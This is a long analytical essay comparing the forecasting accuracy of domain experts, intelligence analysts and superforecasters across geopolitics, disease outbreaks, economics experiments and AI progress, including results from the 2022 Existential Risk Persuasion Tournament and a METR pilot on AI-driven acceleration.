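Extremising makes sense when each person knows only part of what the group knows. Suppose a crowd's average forecast is 70% on a set of questions, but the events happen 85% of the time because each member has only some of the evidence. The average Brier score is then 0.85 × 0.09 + 0.15 × 0.49 = 0.15. Squaring the odds, one way to extremise, turns 70% (odds of 7 to 3) into about 84% (odds of 49 to 9). The score falls to about 0.13, an improvement of roughly 15%, although no forecaster has learned anything or changed their mind. If the crowd had been right to say 70%, the same adjustment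 would have made its score worse.

Goldstein and his colleagues picked All Surveys Logit out of about 20 methods after seeing the results, which tends to make the winner look better than it is. They replied that several others came within 2% of it, so the selection probably explains little of the gap. The choice between broad types of method mattered much more. All Surveys Logit did a third better than the analysts' market, but the plain average of the project's volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than that market. When the volunteers traded in a market of their own, which is the closest to a like-for-like comparison, they did about as well as the analysts.

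The scoring may also have favoured the volunteers who stated probabilities directly. The study scored each question by averaging its daily Brier scores until it closed, which is not a proper scoring rule when an event can close a question early. Suppose a question runs for two weeks, and the event has a 20% chance of happening at the end of the first week and no chance after that. If the event happens, only the first week's forecast counts, but if it doesn't, a second week of forecasting 0% halves the penalty for the first. A forecaster then gets the best expected score by saying 33% in the first week, although the true chance is 20%. Leech and Yagudin point out that the project rewarded these volunteers on this measure, while both markets used a different rule. Nobody has estimated how much this mattered.

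### People, pay and secrecy

Besides the method of aggregation, at least three other things differed between the two sides:

| | Project's best method | Analysts' market |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | Volunteers, some of them superforecasters | Intelligence analysts who chose to take part |
| Information | Public | Public and classified |
| Reward | Gift cards, reportedly worth $150 a year | Points |
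| Combined forecast | Weighted and extremised average | Market price |

We can't tell from a single difference in accuracy how much each of these four causes contributed. Even access to classified reports could have made analysts either more or less accurate. The reports should help, but in experiments, people have given more weight to information they believed was secret, so some analysts may have trusted weak intelligence over good newspaper reporting.

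Secrecy also kept the market small. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, report an estimated 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, or about 44 each, compared with more than 200 each in the project's sample of 743 volunteers. A market price moves only when somebody trades, so if news breaks on Monday and nobody trades until Thursday, the market's forecasts score badly for three days even if every analyst has read the news.

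Yagudin suspects that the analysts would have closed part of the gap if IARPA had combined their forecasts with the project's algorithm, All Surveys Logit. Good Judgment's best counter-argument comes from the tournament's fourth year, when the project ran a market for superforecasters alone. Its chief data scientist found no statistically significant difference between that market and All Surveys Logit on the same questions. If the same had been true a year earlier, a market of superforecasters would have beaten the market of analysts by about a third without using the algorithm. Atanasov (2023) also cites work suggesting that forecasters' skill may matter more than how researchers collect or combine their forecasts.

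This is a reasonable inference, but it combines results from two years with different questions, and failing to find a difference between two methods is weaker evidence than showing that they are equally good. It also compares superforecasters, who were chosen for their accuracy, with analysts who were not. A fair comparison would have used a market made up of only the top 2% of the analysts, or 86 people. Nobody can now run that test on the analysts' market, because its funding ended in 2020.

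### Were the analysts experts on the questions?

Intelligence analysts specialise, but the tournament's questions covered the whole world. Christian Ruhl, who co-wrote a white paper on geopolitical forecasting, pointed out in a comment on Arb's review that the market's forecast for the rouble might have come from an expert on the Horn of Africa. Analysts could pick their questions, so they may have kept to what they knew or used the market as a break from their usual subjects. Without records of who answered what, we can't treat the market's score as the score of experts in their own field, since many of its forecasters may have been dilettantes in Tetlock's sense.

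There is also some evidence that the market was a poor guide to what analysts could do. A 2018 study by Stastny and Lehner compared it with ordinary intelligence reports. Because the reports seldom gave a usable probability, five analysts who had not worked on them divided up the reading and estimated the probabilities that the reports implied, with an average of between two and three analysts to each question. They also gave their own forecasts, before and after reading. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, reanalysed the data:

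| Forecast | Average Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| Analysts' market | 0.188 |
| The five analysts' own forecasts, before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Their first estimate of what the report implied | 0.252 |
| Their own forecasts, updated after reading it | 0.150 |

Stastny and Lehner concluded that the market was more accurate than the reports. Mandel objects that the five analysts' estimates followed their own opinions too closely to be a fair measure of the reports. He also found that the analysts, working alone, were as accurate as the whole market. Their updated forecasts look better still, but the difference from the market could be chance, and the analysts had seen later news as well as the report. Five people are too few to represent the profession, especially when their average scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362. But if lone analysts can match the market, beating it is less impressive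 than the 30% claim suggests.

Analysts also look much better in their ordinary work than the chimpanzee comparison suggests. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, assessed 1,514 forecasts from intelligence reports and found them very well calibrated and very good at separating events that happened from events that didn't. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at separating the two, which may mean that experience helps or that agencies promote good forecasters. Superforecasters did not answer the same questions, so these results can't rank the two groups.

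Warren Hatch, replying to Arb for Good Judgment, said the best results come from using both superforecasters and experts. Samotin and colleagues likewise see crowd forecasts as a complement to traditional analysis. Hatch also complained that most of the research Arb cited didn't include superforecasters. He was right, but this weakens his case as much as Arb's, because a study without superforecasters can't show that they beat experts either.

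The tournaments provide strong evidence that some people consistently forecast better than others. That gives a funder good reason to prefer superforecasters to volunteers with no record, but much weaker reason to prefer them to a researcher with a good forecasting record when the question is about the researcher's own subject.

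## Experts and forecasters in other technical fields

Research on infectious disease comes closer to a fair test than the political tournaments do, because public health professionals and practised generalists have forecast the same outbreaks. As in machine learning, some quantities grow exponentially, formal models exist but often fail, and outsiders can follow much of the data. Economists have made similar comparisons by asking people to predict the results of experiments.

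Most of these studies compare experts with the general public or with experts in related fields. Only a few compare experts with generalists chosen for their accuracy, the comparison that Arb's proposal depends on. The others help show what expertise adds to a forecast and when it stops helping.

### Experts against the public

In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public to predict four figures for the end of the year. They wanted the kinds of people whom journalists were asking for predictions, and recruited them through social media. The group included 65 statisticians, 44 mathematical modellers, 35 clinicians and 19 epidemiologists, some of whom held more than one role. The laypeople also took a numeracy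 test, and the top quarter served as a second comparison group. These were the median predictions:

| | Outcome | Experts | Numerate public | Whole public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 30 | 40 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 30 | 50 |

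The experts came closest on all four questions. The public guessed far too few infections and far too high a death rate, as people would if they mistook confirmed cases for all infections. Many infected people never took a test in early 2020, and an epidemiologist would know to allow for that. Someone who knows what a benchmark score leaves out has a similar advantage in forecasting AI.

The experts' lead was smallest on deaths, the only one of the four figures that officials counted directly. The typical expert was wrong by a factor of 2.5 and the typical numerate layperson by a factor of 3.3, a difference that could be due to chance. Recchia and colleagues calculated the other three outcomes from death rates that a team at Imperial College London estimated later in 2020, so experts who already followed that team's work may have had an advantage. Every group's median prediction was less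 than half the real number of deaths, and averaging the predictions would not have removed this shared bias.

For each figure, participants also gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. A well-calibrated person would capture three of the four answers on average. The experts captured 1.8 and the numerate laypeople 0.7, so the experts knew more but were still much too confident. *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a British survey from March 2020, found the same pattern at a lower level of expertise, with healthcare workers predicting the pandemic better than other people did but still badly underestimating it.

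Economists also predict clearly better than members of the public, at least when those members are a representative sample. *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy* (Grewenig, Gründler and colleagues, 2026) asked 127 professional economists and 6,200 German households to predict the results of a large experiment on education policy. The households were far less accurate, both about average outcomes and about how much difference the policy made.

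*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) found a much smaller lead. It analysed 100 projects on a website where people predict the results of social-science studies, and academics were only slightly more accurate than non-academics. This is probably because non-academics who choose to predict the results of economics experiments are unlike the average German householder. Experts' advantage over non-experts therefore depends heavily on who the non-experts are, and skilled generalist forecasters are very different from a representative sample of the public.

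Pooling forecasts can narrow the gap further. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2019), a literature review, cites many studies in which experts forecast better than novices, but also several in which a large crowd of novices rivalled the combined forecast of a few experts.

### Specialists against experts in neighbouring fields

Evidence from social science gives little reason to think that, beyond some level, more expertise improves forecasts further. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) ran an experiment in which online workers pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes, and varied what they offered the workers. For example, some workers got more money for each press, while others earned money for a charity. DellaVigna and Pope asked 208 academic experts to predict the effect of 15 such treatments, and also asked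 doctoral students, undergraduates, business students and an online sample.

As a group, the academics predicted the number of key presses more accurately than the non-experts did. They were no better at ranking the treatments by effectiveness, so a funder choosing among treatments would have gained nothing by asking them instead of non-experts. Academics who were more senior, were cited more or worked in the relevant field were no more accurate than other academics.

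DellaVigna and Vivalt, using a much larger collection of studies, also found that expertise in a project's field did not increase accuracy. They had 53,298 forecasts, and results for 66 of the 100 projects. Tetlock likewise found that specialists did no better than scholars forecasting outside their precise area. In DellaVigna and Vivalt's data, people who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate, which is a reason not to choose experts by how sure they sound.

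One explanation is that specialists hold on to their first opinion for too long. In *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, academics and policy practitioners predicted whether a trial would succeed. Some received information that should have made them doubt that it would. They tended to stay optimistic, and the researchers who called themselves experts on the subject were especially unresponsive to the new information. If specialists had good reasons for their strong opinions, those opinions should have been more accurate than other people's, but across the 66 projects they weren't.

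Another explanation is that specialist knowledge helps little with the task. In Otis's *Policy choice and the wisdom of crowds*, 863 academics predicted the effects of policies in seven large experiments, on subjects ranging from psychotherapy to vaccination. Only 65% of individual academics could tell which of two policies would work better, compared with 50% expected by chance. If a field's shared theory can only raise a forecaster's accuracy from 50% to 65%, knowing the last ten papers on psychotherapy may add very little.

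Expertise may carry over less between topics in machine learning than in economics. Experiments on savings and on vaccination both depend on how people respond to a nudge or a payment, so an economist who studies one knows something about the other. Someone who trains image models may know less about why a language model fails at long tasks. Arb's scheme could still recruit researchers broadly and see who forecasts well, since the results suggest that it should not begin by looking for the most cited specialist on each question.

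### Experts against chosen forecasters

Studies of expert forecasting often have no generalists to compare with the experts. For instance, *Beyond Traditional Surveillance* (2025) reports that public health experts took five minutes to make fairly good predictions of which influenza strain would dominate. It also states that, without non-experts, the study could not separate the effect of subject knowledge from that of general forecasting ability.

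A project by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and Hypermind, a French forecasting company, included both health professionals and experienced forecasters. The project, described in *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* (Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2021), recruited 562 volunteers to answer 61 questions about 19 diseases between January 2019 and March 2020. A typical question asked how many cases of a disease officials would report by a certain date, and offered ranges such as 21 to 100 or 101 to 300. Just over half the participants were public health professionals, and another 15% worked elsewhere in health. Hypermind also invited people who had done well on its political and business prediction markets. Of the 132 who took part, only 11 had any professional background in health.

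The average participant did no better than someone who gave every answer the same probability, although most participants worked in health. Sell and colleagues scored a version of the Brier score suited to questions with several possible answers, and these are the averages for the 54 questions that opened after Hypermind's forecasters joined:

| Forecast | Average score (lower is better) |
| --- | --- |
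| Average participant | 0.466 |
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.465 |
| Simple average of everyone's forecasts | 0.331 |
| Simple average of the most recent 30% | 0.276 |
| Recent forecasts, weighted by past accuracy and extremised | 0.245 |

Hypermind's forecasters were 23% of the participants but took five of the top ten places on the final leaderboard. People who worked in health were 69% of the participants and took seven. (Two of the ten belonged to both groups.) The winner was one of the few public health professionals with a forecasting record on Hypermind. Arb hoped to find people in machine learning who also had forecasting records.

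But ten places are too few to rank the groups. If skill were spread evenly, a group with 23% of the participants would still take at least five of the ten about 6% of the time. The leaderboard also added up points for each day a forecast beat the median, so it rewarded people for answering many questions as well as for accuracy.

The team compared the two groups directly in a further paper, still unpublished when Arb reviewed the evidence. Leech and Yagudin considered it the only study that set a crowd of forecasters against a crowd of experts. They report that the forecasters were about 3% more accurate, equivalent to lowering a score from 0.250 to about 0.243. In the main study, moving from a simple average to the best algorithm improved the score by 26%. These results suggest that an organisation would gain more from combining forecasts well than from choosing between experts and generalists.

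In the IFP essay, Leech and Yagudin add that experts who also had forecasting experience did best of all. They suggest that the 3% gap may understate the forecasters' advantage, because these experts had chosen to enter a forecasting contest and were probably better at forecasting than their colleagues. That is a fair point about experts in general, but funders can only recruit experts who are willing to forecast. Selection also favored the forecasters, because Hypermind had picked them for their results over several years, while nobody had picked the experts for accuracy. If experts chosen only for their profession came within 3% of these forecasters, the most accurate experts were probably very good.

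This is the most encouraging result for Arb in any field, but the finding that experts with forecasting experience did best may rest on very few people. Only 11 of Hypermind's forecasters worked in health. If the unpublished paper used the same criterion to identify experts, one or two exceptional forecasters could account for much of the group's lead.

Comparisons from the pandemic favour generalists slightly more but are harder to interpret. Leech and Yagudin report that users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, beat a panel of experts at predicting American cases and deaths. The comparison was probably not like for like, because such a website can draw on a large crowd that updates its forecasts daily.

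*Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* compared groups of more similar size. Experts were people with experience of modelling infectious disease or something close to it. Typically, eight experts and ten or eleven non-experts forecast the number of cases and deaths two weeks ahead. Each group's median forecast was less accurate than the median of everyone together. For cases, the experts' error was about 6% larger than the whole crowd's. Some of the crowd's advantage comes from having about 19 people instead of eight, but the result also fits the weaker version of Arb's proposal, which adds experts to a panel without replacing the generalists.

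#### Generalists' forecasts of development trials

Superforecasters have also competed with academics at predicting the results of experiments. In *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, an appeal on Manifund, a website that funds small projects, the economist David Bernard pointed out that most forecasting research is about predicting what the world will look like. People trying to improve the world need to know what difference an action would make, which is harder to learn from the news. He then asked academics, experienced forecasters and laypeople to predict the long-run effects of seven randomised trials.

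Both the academics and the forecasters beat the laypeople. Clancy (2024) reports in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* that the academics who studied such programmes and the superforecasters were about equally accurate in their best guesses, but the superforecasters were better at giving a range that contained the answer. Suppose two people both expect a training programme to raise earnings by 5%, and the true effect is 1%. One gives a range of 4% to 6% and the other −2% to 12%. Their best guesses are equally wrong, but a policymaker who used the second range would know that the effect could be as small as 1%.

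Bernard told Manifund that the forecasters' lead over the academics depended on the measure of accuracy, and he acknowledged that his sample was small. The result is still easy to believe, because superforecasters seem to owe much of their skill to consistency and a realistic idea of their own ignorance, which a good range requires. They were no better than the academics at predicting what the programmes would do, but they were not clearly worse either, which is impressive because the academics studied such programmes for a living.

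DellaVigna and Pope got a similar result with non-experts who had no forecasting record. They picked the most promising non-experts using signs such as effort and accuracy on other treatments, and this group outperformed the academics on treatments not used in the selection. Choosing people by results thus helped more than choosing them by profession. But the academics were not chosen by results, so the comparison doesn't show that the best non-experts would beat the best academics.

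#### Experts on a rare danger

Clancy prefers superforecasters to specialists on the dangers of biotechnology, partly because of a specialist panel's record. For a 2014 report, Gary Ackerman and colleagues asked futurists and biosecurity experts for the probability that various groups would attack with biological weapons between 2013 and 2022. The experts' ranges add up to 1.2 expected attacks at the low ends, 2.75 at the midpoints and 5.4 at the high ends, but there was apparently only one attack.

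This is weak evidence that the experts were too pessimistic. If 2.75 attacks had been the right number to expect, and the attacks were independent, there would still have been a 24% chance of seeing one or none. No generalists answered the same questions, and they might have done worse.

Clancy thinks the pessimism arises because people who are unusually worried about catastrophes are more likely to make a career of studying them, and their work may never correct the worry. A superforecaster with the same tendency would have lost points for it and might never have earned the title. Machine-learning researchers could be biased toward optimism, since people who expect little from AI have less reason to make a career of building it. But those who work on AI because they fear it could share the pessimists' bias.

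### Conditions that favour experts

The studies reach different conclusions about how much expertise helps forecasters, partly because they cover different kinds of questions. Three features of a question seem to matter: whether a trend already gives most of the answer, whether experts know something that others can't find out, and how soon forecasters learn that they were wrong.

#### Stable trends

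McAndrew and colleagues note that statistical models usually beat human intuition where there is plenty of well-organised data, but during the pandemic this could depend on what was being forecast. *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* tested a crowd of researchers and volunteers against a combination of epidemiological models. Two weeks ahead, the crowd's error was 11% smaller than the models' on cases but 26% larger on deaths. A likely reason is that deaths follow infections after a fairly regular delay, so a model can calculate many of the coming deaths from cases that have already happened, whereas the number of new cases depends on how people and governments behave next week.

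In *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, Munday, Rosello and colleagues (2025) found that restricting the crowd to self-described experts did not change this pattern. Judgement was useful for predicting cases whether or not it came from experts. Codi, Luk and colleagues (2022), whose team included staff of Metaculus and Good Judgment, likewise report in *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19 transmission, burden, and preventative measures* that pooled human forecasts often did better than computational models.

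Experts are most useful before there is a trend to follow. McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed specialists in disease modelling 13 times between February and May 2020, when data were scarce and few computational models had published predictions. The specialists could still draw on their experience of other epidemics. The surveys included no generalists for comparison, so we can't tell how much that experience helped.

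Machine learning has questions of both kinds. Forecasting the loss in a training run already under way is like forecasting next week's deaths, because much of the answer is in the numbers so far. Forecasting a score on a benchmark nobody has attempted is more like forecasting in the first month of an epidemic, where researchers should have the most to offer. Leech and Yagudin say one reason models fail in financial markets is that the quantity being forecast changes in response to attention, and benchmark trends can break for the same reason. Once a test becomes famous, developers work on doing well at it, and past scores become a poorer guide to future ones.

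#### Private information

Munday and colleagues tested whether people close to an outbreak could use what they knew to forecast cases. Between November 2019 and March 2020, they interviewed 15 specialists, eight of them from the World Health Organization, about an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. About half of the 40 interviews were with people who were in the affected area or had been there in the previous two weeks. The specialists knew about roads, weather and fighting that might keep medical teams out of a district. For each district, they divided 20 chips, each worth a 5% probability, among possible case counts for the coming month.

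The specialists competed against two fairly simple models that used only the locations of recent cases, each district's population and the districts' positions relative to each other. The specialists' combined forecast was about as accurate as the models' forecasts, but the models were somewhat better at ranking the districts by risk. For December, the specialists correctly picked Mabalako as the most dangerous district, and it had 38 cases. But they gave Mandima a 72% chance of at least two cases, and it had none. They considered Mandima a high risk again in January, and it again had no cases. That month they also gave Beni no chance of reaching 20 cases, and it had 22.

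The study covers a few districts over a few months, as the epidemic was dying down, so local knowledge might help more in a growing one. Still, it suggests that being on the spot doesn't always help. A specialist who knows that a road is flooded can tell that something may go wrong, but not whether there will be one case next month or ten.

Private information is more valuable when it nearly settles the question. Leech and Yagudin give the example of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. American intelligence agencies began warning of a notable risk in early December and later called it very high, while Metaculus users did not put the chance above 50% until mid-February. An agency that can see an army's preparations has more direct evidence of what will happen next than a doctor predicting the spread of a virus.

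Employees of AI laboratories sometimes have this stronger kind of information about their own models. Most researchers' general knowledge of the field is more like the Ebola specialists' knowledge of roads and weather, which is relevant but leaves most of the uncertainty unresolved.

Good public data narrow the gap by helping generalists. Sell and colleagues had the impression that their crowd did better on diseases with reliable, frequent official reports and a lot of press coverage. Generalists can make full use of such reports, but many AI developers publish much less.

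#### Fast feedback

Superforecasters get regular feedback on their forecasts, which Clancy thinks specialists often lack, but practice alone doesn't seem to be enough to make forecasters more accurate. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that a panel of motivated people who forecast repeatedly was more accurate than others, but that repeat forecasters in general were not. They also found that the same people tended to do well from one study to the next, so a funder could use early results to decide whom to keep.

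Machine-learning researchers are well placed to get quick feedback on their forecasts. An economist may wait nine years to learn what a development programme did, but many training experiments finish within hours or weeks. A researcher who wrote down a probability before one experiment a week would have about 50 scored forecasts after a year, whereas the average participant in the disease project answered ten questions. Most researchers don't keep such records, so they learn whether a method worked without learning whether their confidence in it was justified. The feedback would also be limited to the next experiment, and researchers and generalists both have to wait to find out what AI systems will be able to do in ten years.

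## Panels that put both groups to work on AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, brought superforecasters and experts together to forecast AI and other dangers. By mid-2025 enough of the questions had resolved to compare the two groups' accuracy. The Institute now also runs a monthly panel on AI alone. These panels are the most direct evidence on Arb's proposal, although many of the people the Institute counts as AI experts are not machine-learning researchers.

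### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to 31 October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast the risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, along with shorter-term events that might show who was forecasting well. They worked in teams over four stages, and the organisers rewarded both accuracy and written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Forecasting closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so participants hadn't yet seen the surge of investment in language models that followed.

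Accounts of the tournament disagree about the size of each group. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI risk results with the Institute, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. She seems to have swapped the two numbers, because her own table has 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions and the tournament's full report describes 80 experts.

Of the 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025. Four of the results concerned AI benchmarks: MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on dozens of academic and professional subjects; QuALITY, which tests comprehension of long passages; and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students at which AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives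 the probability that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average probability | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

Each ratio is how many times more probable the result was under the experts' forecasts. If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. Someone who initially thought each group was equally likely to have the right probabilities would then be 98% sure that the experts had them.

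But the results weren't independent. Language models improved much faster than most people expected, and that one surprise raised all four scores. Suppose AI could only have progressed either quickly, reaching all four results, or slowly, reaching none. If the experts gave the fast path 25% and the superforecasters gave it 10%, all four results would favour the experts by 2.5 to 1, the same as one result would. The same person would then be only 71% sure. The true strength of the evidence is between these extremes, probably closer to the lower one.

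Both groups also did badly. If we treat each result as a yes-or-no question, the experts' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82, both far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. The experts were less wrong, but on average they still gave a 75% chance that AI would fall short of what it achieved. A government relying on either group in 2022 would have been unprepared for the AI systems of 2025.

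### Who the AI experts were

The tournament's 80 experts included 32 in AI, according to its report. The others were 15 people who studied long-term risks in general, 12 specialists in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and nine in climate. The organisers had contacted university departments, companies' research laboratories and groups working on existential risk, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people expressed interest. Two analysts sorted them by publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements.

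The report describes some of the 32 experts as well-published AI researchers from leading companies and universities, but its description doesn't include a count. According to Astral Codex Ten's *the extinction tournament*, Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a small fraction of the participants. Another participant, who disagreed with McCluskey about the danger from AI, thought that most of those worried about it knew machine learning only superficially. Two people's impressions aren't enough to establish how many of the experts were machine-learning researchers, but they are a good reason not to read "AI expert" as "machine-learning researcher".

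The experts were also more involved in effective altruism and work on existential risk than the superforecasters, which could explain their lead. About 42% of all the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement consider advanced AI a major danger, and in 2022 they were already reading about scaling laws and debating how soon AI would transform the world, even if they didn't train models themselves. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. The experts' better forecasts may reflect the attention they had paid to AI more than any technical skill. If so, a funder could get much of the same benefit by paying generalists to spend 200 hours reading about AI.

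Each figure may also rest on few forecasts, because participants didn't answer every question. For example, only five AI experts forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. They gave this a 9% chance, and the superforecasters gave it 1%. If equally few experts answered the benchmark questions, one or two well-informed people could account for much of the experts' lead.

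Experts were also much more likely to drop out, at a rate of 51% against 19% for superforecasters, according to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a first forecast for a single pandemic question, and waiting more than a week for teammates to respond. The experts who stayed were presumably keener on forecasting than their colleagues, which makes them more like the people Arb wanted to recruit. But the drop-out rate suggests that a funder running a project this demanding would lose many of the experts it signed up.

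### Equal accuracy overall

Across all 38 resolved questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which would move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 57th and could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

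If the experts were ahead on AI but level overall, the superforecasters probably did better on something else, likely climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

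The experts therefore expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made their forecasts more accurate in AI, where progress was fast, but less accurate in climate technology, where it was slow. Both results may have the same cause, which is that people tend to expect a lot of their own field. We can't tell from the four AI results whether the AI experts were better informed or just optimistic, because AI exceeded expectations each time. We would need AI questions on which progress disappointed. Better-informed experts would have given the hoped-for advances lower probabilities than the superforecasters did, while experts who were just optimistic would have given them higher ones.

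Neither group's members beat two rules that require no judgement, one that assumes nothing will change and one that continues the current trend. Many of the questions suited such rules because they were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly. Someone who gives a 3% chance to a nuclear attack that doesn't happen gets a Brier score of 0.0009, while the no-change rule gives it 0% and gets a perfect score of 0. If an attack does happen, the rule gets the worst possible score, 1.

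The no-change rule would have been useless for the four AI results because it assumes that scores stay at their 2022 levels, so its good average must come from other subjects. Trend extrapolation is a stronger competitor in AI, but its lead is an average over 38 questions on several subjects, so we can't tell from it whether the method would have beaten the AI experts on AI.

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the largest gap between groups. In the disease-forecasting project, too, combining forecasts mattered much more than which group the forecasters came from. The median didn't beat trend extrapolation, and there is only weak evidence that it did slightly better than assuming no change.

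In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built a model to estimate when developers will be able to afford enough compute to train AI that transforms the economy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* compares this one AI specialist's assumptions with the superforecasters' forecasts of the same quantities. Both forecasts of how much computing a dollar would buy had already proved wrong, but Cotra's was certain to end up closer, and the current estimate lay outside the superforecasters' 90% range.

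The comparison on spending was less clear. The tournament's forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was too low, because a run exceeded it before the deadline. But Cotra's forecast for 2025 was much higher than estimates of what developers were spending, so she may have erred as far in the other direction. These differences greatly affect long-range forecasts. When the Institute put the superforecasters' numbers into Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090.

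### Risks that nobody can score yet

The tournament's best-known forecasts are about disasters by 2100. A catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people survive. These are the median forecasts for disasters caused by AI, from Hadshar:

| By 2100 | AI experts (29 or 30 people) | Superforecasters (88 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
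| Catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The organisers hoped that accuracy on near-term questions would help show whose long-term forecasts to believe, but so far it hasn't. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and their views on long-term risks. So the experts' better forecasts of benchmarks are weak evidence that their greater fear of AI is justified.

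The organisers also tried reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. They used it for questions whose answers won't be known for decades, in the hope that people who are good at this are also good at forecasting events. Superforecasters got better reciprocal scores than experts, and within each group people with better scores tended to see less danger. The five AI experts in the top fifth put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. But Hadshar points out that the superforecasters did better only at predicting other superforecasters' views, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' views. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have discussed forecasts with each other a lot, so they may already know each other's views.

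The timing of advanced AI is not the main source of disagreement between the groups either. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI had arisen by 2070. Among those who answered, this raised the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%, which was still six times as high. Participants who doubted that AI would kill everyone gave two reasons that are not about machine learning: the logistics would be extremely hard, and an AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places.

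Small probabilities like these may depend partly on how the organisers asked for them. When they surveyed the public, people who answered in odds put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. In the comments on the tournament's announcement, an employee of the Forecasting Research Institute guessed that the effect would be smaller among the participants, because most of the experts had thought about the subject before and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but a reader replied that even a much smaller effect could change the estimates enormously.

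Forecasts of biological risk are just as hard to check. The Institute has also had experts and skilled forecasters estimate how far language models might raise that risk. If one group put the chance of a biological disaster at 1% a year and the other at 3%, ten years without a disaster would have a probability of 90% under the first estimate and 74% under the second, which would favour the lower estimate by only about 1.2 to 1. Forecasting this risk also requires knowing what a model can do and what it takes to produce and spread a pathogen, and a machine-learning researcher may know no more about pathogens than a generalist does.

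### A pilot on runaway progress

The experts on one small panel were closer to the researchers Arb had in mind, who are keen to forecast, except that nobody had selected these experts for accuracy. In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked the eight experts and ten superforecasters whether AI systems that can do AI research would greatly speed up progress. All eight experts had some experience of forecasting trends in AI. One had a doctorate in computer science, another had a master's degree in a relevant subject, and three more had done research in machine learning.

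The main question was whether AI would progress as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. METR measured progress by "effective compute", which combines spending on computing with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much compute as an old one, and its algorithms need half as much compute for the same result, effective compute has risen fourfold. No single test can fairly compare models of very different ability, so METR's definition relies on the judgement of an imaginary panel of experts. Two forecasters who expected the same technology could therefore give different answers.

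The experts gave such an acceleration a median probability of 20% and the superforecasters 8%. METR then asked everyone to suppose that AI systems outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, close to the experts', which barely changed at 20.5%. Supposing that AI succeeded on tasks that take people a day made little difference to either group, since many participants already expected this by 2027.

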